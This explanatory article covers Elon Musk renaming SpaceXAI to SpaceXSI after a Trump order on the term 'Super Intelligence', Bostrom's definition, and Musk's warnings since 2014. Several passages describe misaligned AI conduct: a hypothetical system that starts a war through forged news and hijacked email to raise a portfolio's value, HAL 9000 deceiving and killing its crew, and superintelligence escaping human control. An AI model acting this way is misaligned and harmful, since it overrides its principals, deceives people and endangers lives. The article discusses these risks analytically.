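# Elon Musk's renaming of SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI and his warnings about superintelligence

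## The renaming of October 2026

On 4 October 2026, Elon Musk announced SpaceXSI as the new name for SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence (AI) unit of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he runs. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence. Five days earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered US federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk has warned since 2014 that superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, could end humanity.

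Musk also heads the carmaker Tesla. Gil (2026) reported in *Softbank CEO Shoots Down Musk’s Plan for Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire. SpaceX's AI unit makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Grok competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The unit also operates X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Musk announced the new name.

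Some terms from AI research are needed to follow Musk's warnings. Frontier models are the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Developers train them on very large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what a model will do in a situation that its training did not cover. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. When alignment fails in a weak system, someone can correct the system or switch it off. A superintelligence, being far more capable than its makers, might evade correction, a situation researchers call loss of control. If its aims conflicted with human survival, the outcome might be extinction or a lesser catastrophe from which humanity's prospects never recovered. The risk of either is usually called existential risk. How likely any of this is remains in dispute, including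 among people who build frontier models.

### The order of 29 September

Trump proposed replacing "artificial" with "super" in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September. He called "super" a "much more accurate term" and said that all United States documents would adopt it, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his own network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump signed the order about a week after the speech.

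The document he signed, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), is Executive Order 14434. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. This one tells them to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, lists what the instruction covers:

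- official correspondence and public communications
- websites
- reports and policy documents
- other materials that are not statutes

The instruction is not retroactive. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or the executive later changes it, and agencies need not rewrite old documents. Even for new documents, the order applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", which Stanciuc read as an admission that it may not apply very widely.

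For now the new term covers exactly the technology that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a proper definition. Dickey, a lawyer who specialises in data privacy and AI, writes in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal must also address possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes and any further executive action that may be appropriate. Dickey expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies in the meantime, with "SI" in federal papers and "AI" nearly everywhere else.

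The administration says it changed the name because the old one undersells the technology. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order objects that "artificial intelligence" implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced that name in 1955, in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order, quoted at length in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), states that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term first came into use.

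The order does not bind private companies, the states or Congress. Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026) notes that the directive concerns usage inside the executive branch and that Musk voluntarily extended it to a business. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said in early December that Congress would not adopt the new term either, except for a frontier model that had reached or come close to superintelligence. Trump has applied softer pressure by calling anyone who still uses the old term "the enemy". Wiley also expects "SI" to appear in solicitations and procurement papers, where firms that sell to the government will see it, though they can respond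 without renaming themselves.

The agencies have complied unevenly. Some changed their wording at once. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, has had a web page on the subject since June 2017. By the afternoon of 30 September the page was titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and carried a summary of the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and standards. Other agencies were less consistent. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global supply chain for AI, introduces it as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. Two months on, agencies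 were still mixing the two terms, and a private company had less reason than a federal agency to use the new one.

### Musk's posts of 4 October

Musk was at the White House the day Trump signed the order. He attended a luncheon on Super Intelligence with other technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge. He did not announce his own company's new name until the following Sunday.

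*Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) gives the order of that day's posts. In the morning Musk wrote, as quoted by Open Magazine, "No more AI. SI, it's better." He also described SpaceX as a superintelligence company. Later a user on X asked him whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change."

That six-word reply was the whole announcement. Musk gave no timetable, and SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment. He did not define Super Intelligence, and his only reason for preferring it was that it was "better". Open Magazine pointed out that he also announced no change to the unit's technology or operations. It is unclear whether anyone at SpaceX had planned the new name or Musk was simply agreeing with a fan. The morning's posts suggest that he already had the vocabulary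 in mind, but publicly, at least, the specific proposal came from somebody else.

The post describing SpaceX as a superintelligence company is the hardest to interpret. Musk may have been using the government's new label, in which case he was saying little more than that SpaceX makes AI. Or he may have meant an intellect far beyond the best human minds, which would mean he was describing the thing he had warned about as his company's business. His other posts that day don't make clear which he meant.

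### A unit with many names

Musk founded the business in 2023 as xAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and on 6 July it took the name SpaceXAI and a new logo. Musk agreed to replace that name ninety days later. By Constantin's count, SpaceXSI would be the unit's third name in one year. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, described the news as "another identity change".

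The July renaming makes the October one weaker evidence of deep conviction than if, say, a company had given up a name it had held for decades. A business that has just changed its name already has signs, accounts and paperwork in flux, so swapping one letter is less disruptive than it would be for an old brand. But the July change had an obvious commercial explanation, because xAI had a new owner and the new name identified that owner to customers. Musk pointed to no comparable event in October, and the only visible change since July was in the government's vocabulary.

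### How far the new name has spread

The SpaceX unit's account on X still had the old name when Reuters published its report on 4 October. Constantin, writing the next morning, could not confirm when the new name would take effect and treated the change as something that might not happen.

By the end of the month SpaceX was using the name commercially. In October it launched the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network, a programme for outside firms that sell or build on Grok. Kovar (2026) described it on 28 October in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*. The programme has two branches, each with three tiers. "Transformation partners" are consultants, systems integrators and services firms that install Grok across a customer's business. "Marketplace partners" are mostly software makers that write plug-ins connecting Grok to tools the customer already has. More than 130 firms had joined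 in the early-access phase, including Tech Mahindra, EPAM Systems and NTT Data. Kovar calls it the SpaceXSI programme, but he mostly calls the business "SpaceX" and uses SpaceXSI for it in only a few places.

So the change went beyond a post on X, but the partner network is only modest evidence of what the name means inside the company. Scott Blahauvietz, an executive at Ahead, one of the partner firms, told Kovar that SpaceX's AI business had lacked a mature partner programme and that much of the new one came from Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX bought in the summer for $60 billion in stock. He said the programme resembles those of other frontier model providers, with tiers that depend on a partner's capability, its engineers and some customer metrics. None of this depends on whether the product is superintelligence. The new term appears in the names of the unit and its sales network,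 but the models and chatbot that the partners sell are still called Grok.

It is less clear whether any legal name has changed. A company can trade under a new brand without renaming any legal entity, and the partner network is evidence only of the brand. Neither Constantin nor Kovar reports that SpaceX has renamed the entity that owns Grok, or that it has used the new name in its filings with the securities regulator. Whether and when the unit's X account changed is also unconfirmed. Musk did promise the name on 4 October, however, and SpaceX was using it commercially before the end of the month.

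A company adopting its government's preferred word would be a minor matter of branding if Musk had not warned about superintelligence himself. He endorsed *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out how superintelligent systems might escape human control, and he has continued to warn about them while building frontier models. He now puts the word on what he sells, which raises the question of what the renaming shows about his beliefs.

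## What superintelligence means, and what the new label means

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book Musk recommended, tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom later specifies that the comparison is with the best human minds, and concedes that the definition is still vague. He does not say how large a margin counts as "greatly", or how many domains a system can be bad at and still qualify.

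The definition requires both breadth and a wide margin, and a system can have one without the other. The chess program Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006, but Bostrom says it is not a superintelligence, because it is clever only at chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have the breadth, since it could do roughly any intellectual task a human can, but it might do those tasks no better than a competent person. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual ranking, in which AGI would equal human reasoning and superintelligence would surpass AGI, and describes both as theoretical.

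Bostrom thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Once software could do everything a person can, its owners could run it on faster hardware and copy it thousands of times. He describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

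By definition, a superintelligence need not be dangerous, or even a computer. An enhanced human brain would qualify if it were capable enough. Bostrom argues for the danger separately, partly on the ground that a highly capable system could have almost any goal. His argument depends on the system having a broad range of skills. Those that worry him most include strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and technological research. A machine far better than humans at all of these might be able to stop people from switching it off, but a machine that could only play chess could not.

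### The definition in the order

Trump's order defines Super Intelligence to include everything covered by "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Giella quotes the provision, which describes a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the statute, such systems take in information about their surroundings, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to produce options for information or action.

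The provision sets no level of ability, so a system legally counts as artificial intelligence whether its predictions are poor or superb. Trump's January 2025 order on American dominance in AI, published in the Federal Register (2025), also gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning set out in section 9401(3). "AI" in the earlier order therefore refers to the same systems as "SI" in the later one.

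Bostrom's definition doesn't fall entirely within the government's, because it also covers intellects that are not machines. The government's phrase "human-defined objectives" is also hard to apply to the system he and Musk fear most, one that pursues goals no person chose. A lawyer would probably answer that the statute concerns only what a system *can* do with objectives that people give it, so even a disobedient system meets the definition. If that is right, any superintelligent machine would also be Super Intelligence, but hardly any of what the government now calls Super Intelligence is superintelligent.

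### Four systems under both definitions

| System | Super Intelligence, as the order defines it | Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from marked mail | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | No, because it has only one skill |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | Not shown |
| System that has proved famous open theorems | Yes | Not on that ground alone |

A spam filter predicts whether each new message is junk and sorts it. People set its objective, and an inbox is a virtual environment. If an agency's website described its filter as AI in August, a new page about the same filter should describe it as Super Intelligence. A filter that only checks messages against a list of forbidden words might fall outside the statute, because it doesn't build a model from data.

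Modern chess engines beat every human player, but that isn't why the statute covers them. It would cover a bad engine as well.

Grok is a more serious candidate. SpaceX introduced Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026 as its most capable language model to date, so it was new when Musk announced the name SpaceXSI. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's test results. On CursorBench 4.0, which SpaceX's own subsidiary Cursor developed, Grok 4.7 completed tasks for an average of $4.69 each, which put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It also clearly beat Fable 5.1 on benchmarks of legal work and chip design, though on chip design it scored below GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

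Those results suggest that Grok competes with the leading models but doesn't lead on every test. SpaceX selected the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. An independent index that combines many tests would be better evidence of Grok's rank. But even a reliable rank would not settle whether Grok is a superintelligence, because Bostrom's comparison is with people. Whether Grok 4.7 ranks above or below GPT-6 Astra at chip design, it could be better or worse at it than the best engineers. SpaceX would have to show that Grok greatly outperforms the leading experts in nearly every field, and three benchmarks that mostly compare it with other models cannot show that.

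SpaceX built Grok 4.7 to work with Grok Bot, software that splits a complex job among several AI agents, which work in parallel and check each other's output. This resembles the collective superintelligence in Bostrom's book, which would also consist of many cooperating minds. But Bostrom reserved the term for a group that vastly outperforms anything that now exists, including large human organisations, and dividing up the work does not by itself get a system to that level.

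The theorem-proving system is the hardest case to classify. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it, so the system clearly far exceeds humans on at least that problem. If it only does mathematics, it is a narrow system like Deep Fritz, though much more impressive. If it is a general-purpose model that also writes software and does physics, it has some breadth, and whether it counts as superintelligent depends on how well it does everything else, such as planning over several years, persuading people or running a laboratory. Someone could reasonably consider such a system close to superintelligence. Bostrom's definition doesn't rule that out, because he never specified how much "virtually all" leaves out.

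### The definition still to come

The draft that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had to submit within 60 days could change these answers. Stanciuc notes that Kratsios must also decide whether the new definition should replace the one now in the statute. He could keep the present scope and change only the name, so the spam filter would still count as "SI". Or he could set a threshold of ability that limits "SI" to the most capable systems. Agencies would then need another term for the rest, and "AI" would be the obvious choice.

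The law firm Wiley expects the draft to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He presented advances in SI as an opportunity for growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Wiley's summary of the speech does not suggest a threshold for SI. The firm says amendments might affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, among other laws. It warns that the order may have further consequences if federal wording diverges from that of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

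It is unclear whether Kratsios submitted the draft by 28 November. When Giella explained on 6 December what the government meant by the term, she gave the definition borrowed from 9401(3), so that definition was apparently still in use. Under it, any company that makes a chatbot can truthfully call itself an SI company. If Congress enacted a threshold, the name SpaceXSI would sound like a claim about how capable Grok is.

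### The case for the term and the objections to it

Trump's main complaint is about the word "artificial". *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations it "makes intelligence fake". At the White House a week later, he said the old name made the technology sound like a hoax. But "artificial" can mean either fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. His complaint applies only to the first sense, and McCarthy's 1955 phrase makes sense in the second, as intelligence that people build. The public does not seem to share Trump's complaint. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from the week of the order in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

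The order makes a better argument, that today's frontier systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It says they amplify human ingenuity and, as they improve, "increasingly represent" a new era. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, similarly defended the term to Giella, saying it acknowledges where the technology is already heading. The systems that proved famous theorems lend this some support, since probably few people in 1955 expected them so soon, if at all.

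The order's label has two problems. First, the order's reasons concern frontier systems, but the label applies to everything in the statute, including systems that have hardly improved in years. Second, if officials call every chatbot Super Intelligence, they will need another term for a machine that outthinks everyone.

Newsom's objection is mainly about continuity. The day after Trump signed, he told California's agencies to keep the old term, which did not require a view on how capable the technology is. Lieu's objection is about accuracy, and he makes an exception for frontier models at or near what he calls "the high bar of super intelligence," using the president's two words in something like Bostrom's sense. His rule is sensible but would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide which models are close to that bar, and the theorem-proving system shows how much people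 could disagree.

Other critics doubt that the old name was too modest. The writer David Litt argues in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) that public language about AI already puts too much weight on intelligence and too little on artifice. On that view, the executive order removes the more useful word, "artificial", which reminds people that companies design these systems and choose what to sell. TechRadar's opinion piece *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* complains that Washington is passing off a change of terminology as a technological strategy. That criticism is fair to the order, which does little except change words, but less fair to the force, a White House-led group with 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies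 report hacks.

The new label, which Lawler describes as an attempt to evoke the technology's promise without its bad associations, was also a strange choice for anyone hoping to calm the public. Many people who study the risks associate superintelligence with human extinction, as Jason Blazakis points out in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect ever more powerful AI to bring abundance, he writes, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence that nobody can control to kill everyone. Blazakis argues that Trump has entered this dispute about how AI will turn out by adopting the word.

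On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call reports that the bill applies the term to AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The first test is close to Bostrom's, but a narrow system that was very good at designing viruses might meet the second. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, which some systems well short of superintelligence might have.

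Trump has used "superintelligence" in more than one sense. In the same week as the bill, he began a sentence with "AI" and went on to say, "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins". On 4 December he defended the term again but added, as Giella reports, that the technology "might be too super" at times, and he called for a little care. The remark makes sense only if Trump was thinking, at least for a moment, of systems capable enough to be dangerous, rather than ordinary AI such as spam filters.

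### The charge of contradiction

A similar slide makes it easy to accuse Musk of contradicting himself. The accusation can take the form of an argument:

1. Musk has said that superintelligence may destroy humanity.
2. Musk now says that his company makes superintelligence.
3. A person who makes what he has warned about either no longer believes the warning or is building the danger knowingly.
4. Therefore Musk either no longer believes his warning or is building the danger knowingly.

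The conclusion follows only if "superintelligence" means the same thing in the first two steps. If it has Bostrom's meaning in both, the first step is true, but the second says that Musk claims to make an intellect far beyond the best human minds. The new name alone doesn't establish that he claims this, because it matches the government's word for all AI.

If both steps use the government's meaning, the second is trivially true, because Grok is artificial intelligence and the government calls all artificial intelligence Super Intelligence. But the first step then means that Musk considers all artificial intelligence, including spam filters, a threat to human survival, and he has never warned of that. The argument looks persuasive because a reader naturally gives each step the meaning that makes it true, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

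Musk has used the word "AI" loosely, and a critic might reply that he never distinguished it from "superintelligence". When he recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, for example, he urged people to be careful with "AI". But the book is about superintelligence, and a warning about a field need not apply to everything in it. Someone who calls biology dangerous probably has engineered viruses in mind, not the whole field.

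A better reply for the critic is to leave out the new name. Musk's company named superintelligence as a goal in 2023, the year he founded it, and used the word in the strong sense. If the second step becomes "Musk's company is trying to make superintelligence", the word keeps one meaning throughout, and nobody needs to show that Grok has reached the goal. This argument is much stronger than the original, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened in October 2026, and anyone could have made it three years earlier.

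Its conclusion also doesn't show that Musk is contradicting himself. He can accept that he is knowingly building something dangerous, and argue that others will build it anyway and that someone who takes the risk seriously should do it first. That may be a bad reason, and he may hold it out of self-interest, but a person can consistently believe that a technology might kill everyone and that the chances are better if he takes part. The dispute is then over whether his taking part does improve the chances, which doesn't depend on his company's name.

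### Which meaning Musk's posts support

Most of what Musk said around the time of the renaming fits the government's meaning. At the White House on 29 September, some other technology executives kept saying "AI", but Musk, according to Lawler, "caught himself and pivoted to 'SI'". People correct themselves like that when they want another word for the same thing. If Musk had meant an intellect far beyond human ability, the switch would have changed what he was talking about.

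His post of 4 October, "No more AI. SI, it's better", works in the same way. Coming five days after the order, it much more likely expresses a preference between two names than a view that very intelligent machines are better than ordinary ones. Later that day he agreed to the name SpaceXSI, which replaced "AI" with "SI". Some AI companies told Lawler that they planned to say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, so Musk was not alone in treating the change as one of vocabulary. He went further by putting the term in a brand.

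The post that described SpaceX as a superintelligence company is less clear, mainly because of the AI unit's 2023 goal. Musk may have been using the government's label again, or he may have meant that SpaceX's purpose is to build superintelligence, which has been its AI unit's purpose from the start. It is hard to tell which he meant, and he may not have decided himself. Neither reading reveals a new belief about the danger.

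Little supports a third reading, that SpaceX already had a superintelligence, which is the only one that would make the post startling. Thirteen days earlier, SpaceX had presented Grok 4.7 as its most capable language model, with a lower score than a rival's on chip design, and Musk announced no new system with the new name. If he believed his company had just built what he had warned about for twelve years, he would presumably have mentioned it.

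## What Musk has warned of since 2014

Musk's warnings about superintelligence include claims about how likely a catastrophe is, how it would happen, when superintelligence will arrive, and what people should do about it. He could be right about one and wrong about the rest. He still says that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he has repeatedly changed his prediction of when it will arrive. He once demanded a regulator, but now proposes that AI companies inspect each other's models.

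| Date | Occasion | On the danger | On what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2014 | Twitter posts and a talk at MIT | Probably the biggest existential threat | Some regulatory oversight |
| July 2017 | Speech to US governors | A fundamental risk to civilisation | Regulate before the harm, not after |
| March 2018 | South by Southwest festival | Far more dangerous than nuclear weapons | A public body to oversee developers |
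| March 2023 | Open letter | Labs are racing to build what they cannot control | A six-month pause, and new regulators |
| August 2024 | Post on California's SB 1047 | A potential risk to the public | Pass the bill |
| October 2024 | Summit in Riyadh | A 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" | Pay close attention |
| April 2026 | Testimony against OpenAI | "It could kill us all" | "AI-human symbiosis" |
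| July 2026 | Interview with *The Economist* | People unlikely to be in control in ten years | Rival labs review each other's models |
| December 2026 | Interview with *Tablet* | The chance of near or total extinction is not zero | Have more children and settle people beyond Earth |

In early August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another post, which Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates to 3 August, he wrote that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was looking increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts and is not needed after that.

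Musk's fears became famous through a speech on 24 October at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes the speech and both Twitter posts. Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He added that in the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out.

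Reports often misstate Musk's words slightly. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* replaces "demon" with "devil" in its headline and near the start of the article, and uses the right word only when it quotes the passage in full. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework. In ITPro's longer quotation, Musk said only that he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". In July 2026, *The Economist* posted an interview under a title stating that humans will no longer be in control in ten years, but Musk had said only that it was unlikely that they would be.

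Musk usually says just "AI" in these warnings, but in March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, he distinguished between two kinds. He said digital superintelligence was a risk to the species, while narrow AI would lead to job losses and better weapons but did not pose that risk. His later statements, including the one he made under oath, are less precise.

### How likely a catastrophe is

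Musk gave no probability in 2014, but his warnings became more emphatic over the next few years. In July 2017 he told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI threatened the existence of civilisation in a way that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food did not. Eight months later, in Austin, he dropped the "potentially" from his earlier comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and said that AI was far more dangerous.

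His most pessimistic estimate dates from the same period. *Rolling Stone* reported in November 2017 that he had told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that efforts to make AI safe had perhaps a 5% to 10% chance of success. Unsafe AI might not cause extinction, so those odds don't amount to a 90% chance of extinction. Still, it seems unlikely that someone who gave them in 2017 would also have said that things would probably turn out well.

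In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, that AI had about a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. That October he told a summit in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance of perhaps 10% to 20% "that it goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*.

Musk has given the same 10% to 20% range for the chance that AI goes bad and the chance that it causes human extinction. AI could go bad in many ways that most people would survive, so extinction must be the less likely of the two. As far as anyone has reported, Musk did not derive the range from anything. He took it from Hinton and added "could be". He probably means that catastrophe is unlikely, but far too likely to ignore.

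On 28 April 2026 he repeated the warning under oath in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, of abandoning its non-profit mission. "It could kill us all," he told the jury, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). He said he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that the day it might surpass human intelligence was "approaching fast". He wanted a future like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity.

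The oath adds only limited weight. A witness can lie about what he believes, but the word "could" makes the claim so weak that almost anyone who worries about AI would swear to it. Musk also had a reason to sound alarmed, since his case portrayed him as the founder who cared about the danger. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft.

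Musk had expressed the fear in public more than a decade before the trial, which is better evidence that he didn't invent it for the trial. By Roytburg's account, he told the court that his concerns crystallised in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. But the Twitter posts and the MIT talk came in 2014, so the quarrel with Page may have led him to act on a fear he already had.

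In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, asked Musk whether he still put the chance that killer robots would end humanity at 10% to 20%. He did not dispute the figure, according to 赵's Chinese account of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*. She then asked whether he would board a rocket with the same chance of exploding and killing him. He said he would, and that people could only make the bad outcome less likely.

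The Chinese headline attributes the rocket comparison to Musk, but Beddoes made it. The comparison is too generous to Musk, because someone who boards a dangerous rocket risks his own life, while AI that kills everyone would also kill people who never agreed to the risk. Musk replied that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, so nobody can opt out.

His estimate has therefore been roughly stable since 2024, though his view in 2017 was much darker. His attitude has changed more. In 2018 he called it insane that nobody was regulating AI, but in 2026 he spoke of similar or better odds as something to accept, and thought great benefits for everyone were the most likely result.

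### How it would happen

Musk's two images from 2014 describe different disasters. In the first, an overconfident man summons a demon and loses control of it. In the second, humanity is a boot loader, a small program that starts a larger one, which then takes over. The second disaster requires no malice and could happen even if every machine humanity built worked as intended.

He gave the governors a more concrete example in 2017. In it, an investor tells an AI system to maximise the value of a portfolio and gives it no other instructions. The system might buy shares in arms makers, bet against companies that sell consumer goods, and then start a war. Fake news, forged press releases and messages from hijacked email accounts might be enough to set two governments against each other.

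The system in this story does what its owner asked, but by means the owner would never have accepted, which is a plain case of failed alignment. It needs only some of the skills that worry Bostrom, chiefly planning, hacking and persuasion, so a system well short of superintelligence might start a war. That makes the example more plausible than the demon, but less clearly a warning about superintelligence.

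In 2026 Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on the interview programme *The Builders* that the most important principle of alignment was to make AI seek the truth and be curious about the universe. The cause of danger he emphasised this time, as 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) renders the conversation in Chinese, was training a model to accept two contradictory propositions as true. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL finds that it can obey both orders by delivering the crew dead.

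This explanation suits Musk, who sells Grok and has long promoted it as a truth-seeking AI. It may still be partly right, since a system with conflicting instructions can behave unpredictably. But it doesn't cover his own 2017 example of an AI that starts a war to raise the value of a portfolio. That AI has no false beliefs or contradictory orders, and its plan may work because it understands the markets and the two governments perfectly. Honesty and curiosity would not stop it unless it also cared about the people the war would harm.

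Musk's view of control has changed the most. In the demon story, losing control of the demon is the disaster. By 2026 he expected people to lose control of AI but thought they would probably be fine. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), he told Isaacson that if digital intelligence reached a million times the total of biological intelligence, it was hard to imagine people controlling it, just as chimpanzees do not give orders to humans. He had made the same comparison to *The Economist* when he said that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years.

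Musk's estimates together imply, though he has not said so, that a superintelligence nobody controls would usually leave humanity alone or treat it well. If people are unlikely to remain in control, the chance that they lose it is above 50%. If the chance of catastrophe is at most 20%, then catastrophe can follow in at most 40% of the cases in which people lose control. If the chance of losing control is 90%, that share falls to about 22%.

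He offers two reasons. One is that people rarely bother to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and a superintelligence might have as little interest in ruling people. The other is that a curious AI would want humanity to continue and spread to other planets, because people are interesting.

Neither is very reassuring. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for reasons that have little to do with chimpanzees. Those in nature reserves do better because some people decided to protect them, and the problem of alignment is how to make a superintelligence decide to protect humans. Curiosity doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Scientists found chimpanzees fascinating for decades and still ran medical experiments on them. A curious superintelligence might keep only a few people alive, or might not let them live as they wished.

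虎嗅网's summary of the *Builders* conversation also includes a concern that warnings about AI could themselves do harm. If developers train AI on text full of stories in which a machine awakens and destroys humanity, a superintelligence might absorb that hostility. According to the summary, the technology industry should therefore give it more hopeful accounts of the future to learn from. The same concern would apply to some of Musk's most widely quoted statements.

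### When superintelligence will arrive

Musk has made forecasts about AI since at least November 2014, when he posted a comment on the website Edge that he soon deleted. He wrote that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most, and that he was not referring to narrow AI. His main forecasts since then are specific enough to compare with events.

| Forecast made | What he expected | When it was due | Position in December 2026 |
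|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | 2019 to 2024 | No catastrophe |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | Mid-2025 | Wrong |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Wrong, except in some fields |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Not yet due |
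| October 2024 | AI that can do anything a human can | Late 2025 to late 2026 | Wrong as stated |
| October 2024 | AI that can do what all humans can do together | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Not yet due |

The first row is the hardest to judge, because Musk wrote of a risk, and a risk can be real even if nothing happens. His July 2020 forecast to *The New York Times* is easier to check. In the middle of 2025, AI was not vastly smarter than people, although it was much better at mathematics and programming than most experts in 2020 had expected.

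Musk's 2024 forecasts were wrong by a smaller margin. AI has since proved theorems that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove, so on some problems it is plainly smarter than any single human. But Musk told the Riyadh summit that AI would be able to do anything a person can, which includes nursing a patient, rewiring a house and running a school. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Tesla's own humanoid robot, Optimus, still needed people to operate it at the time.

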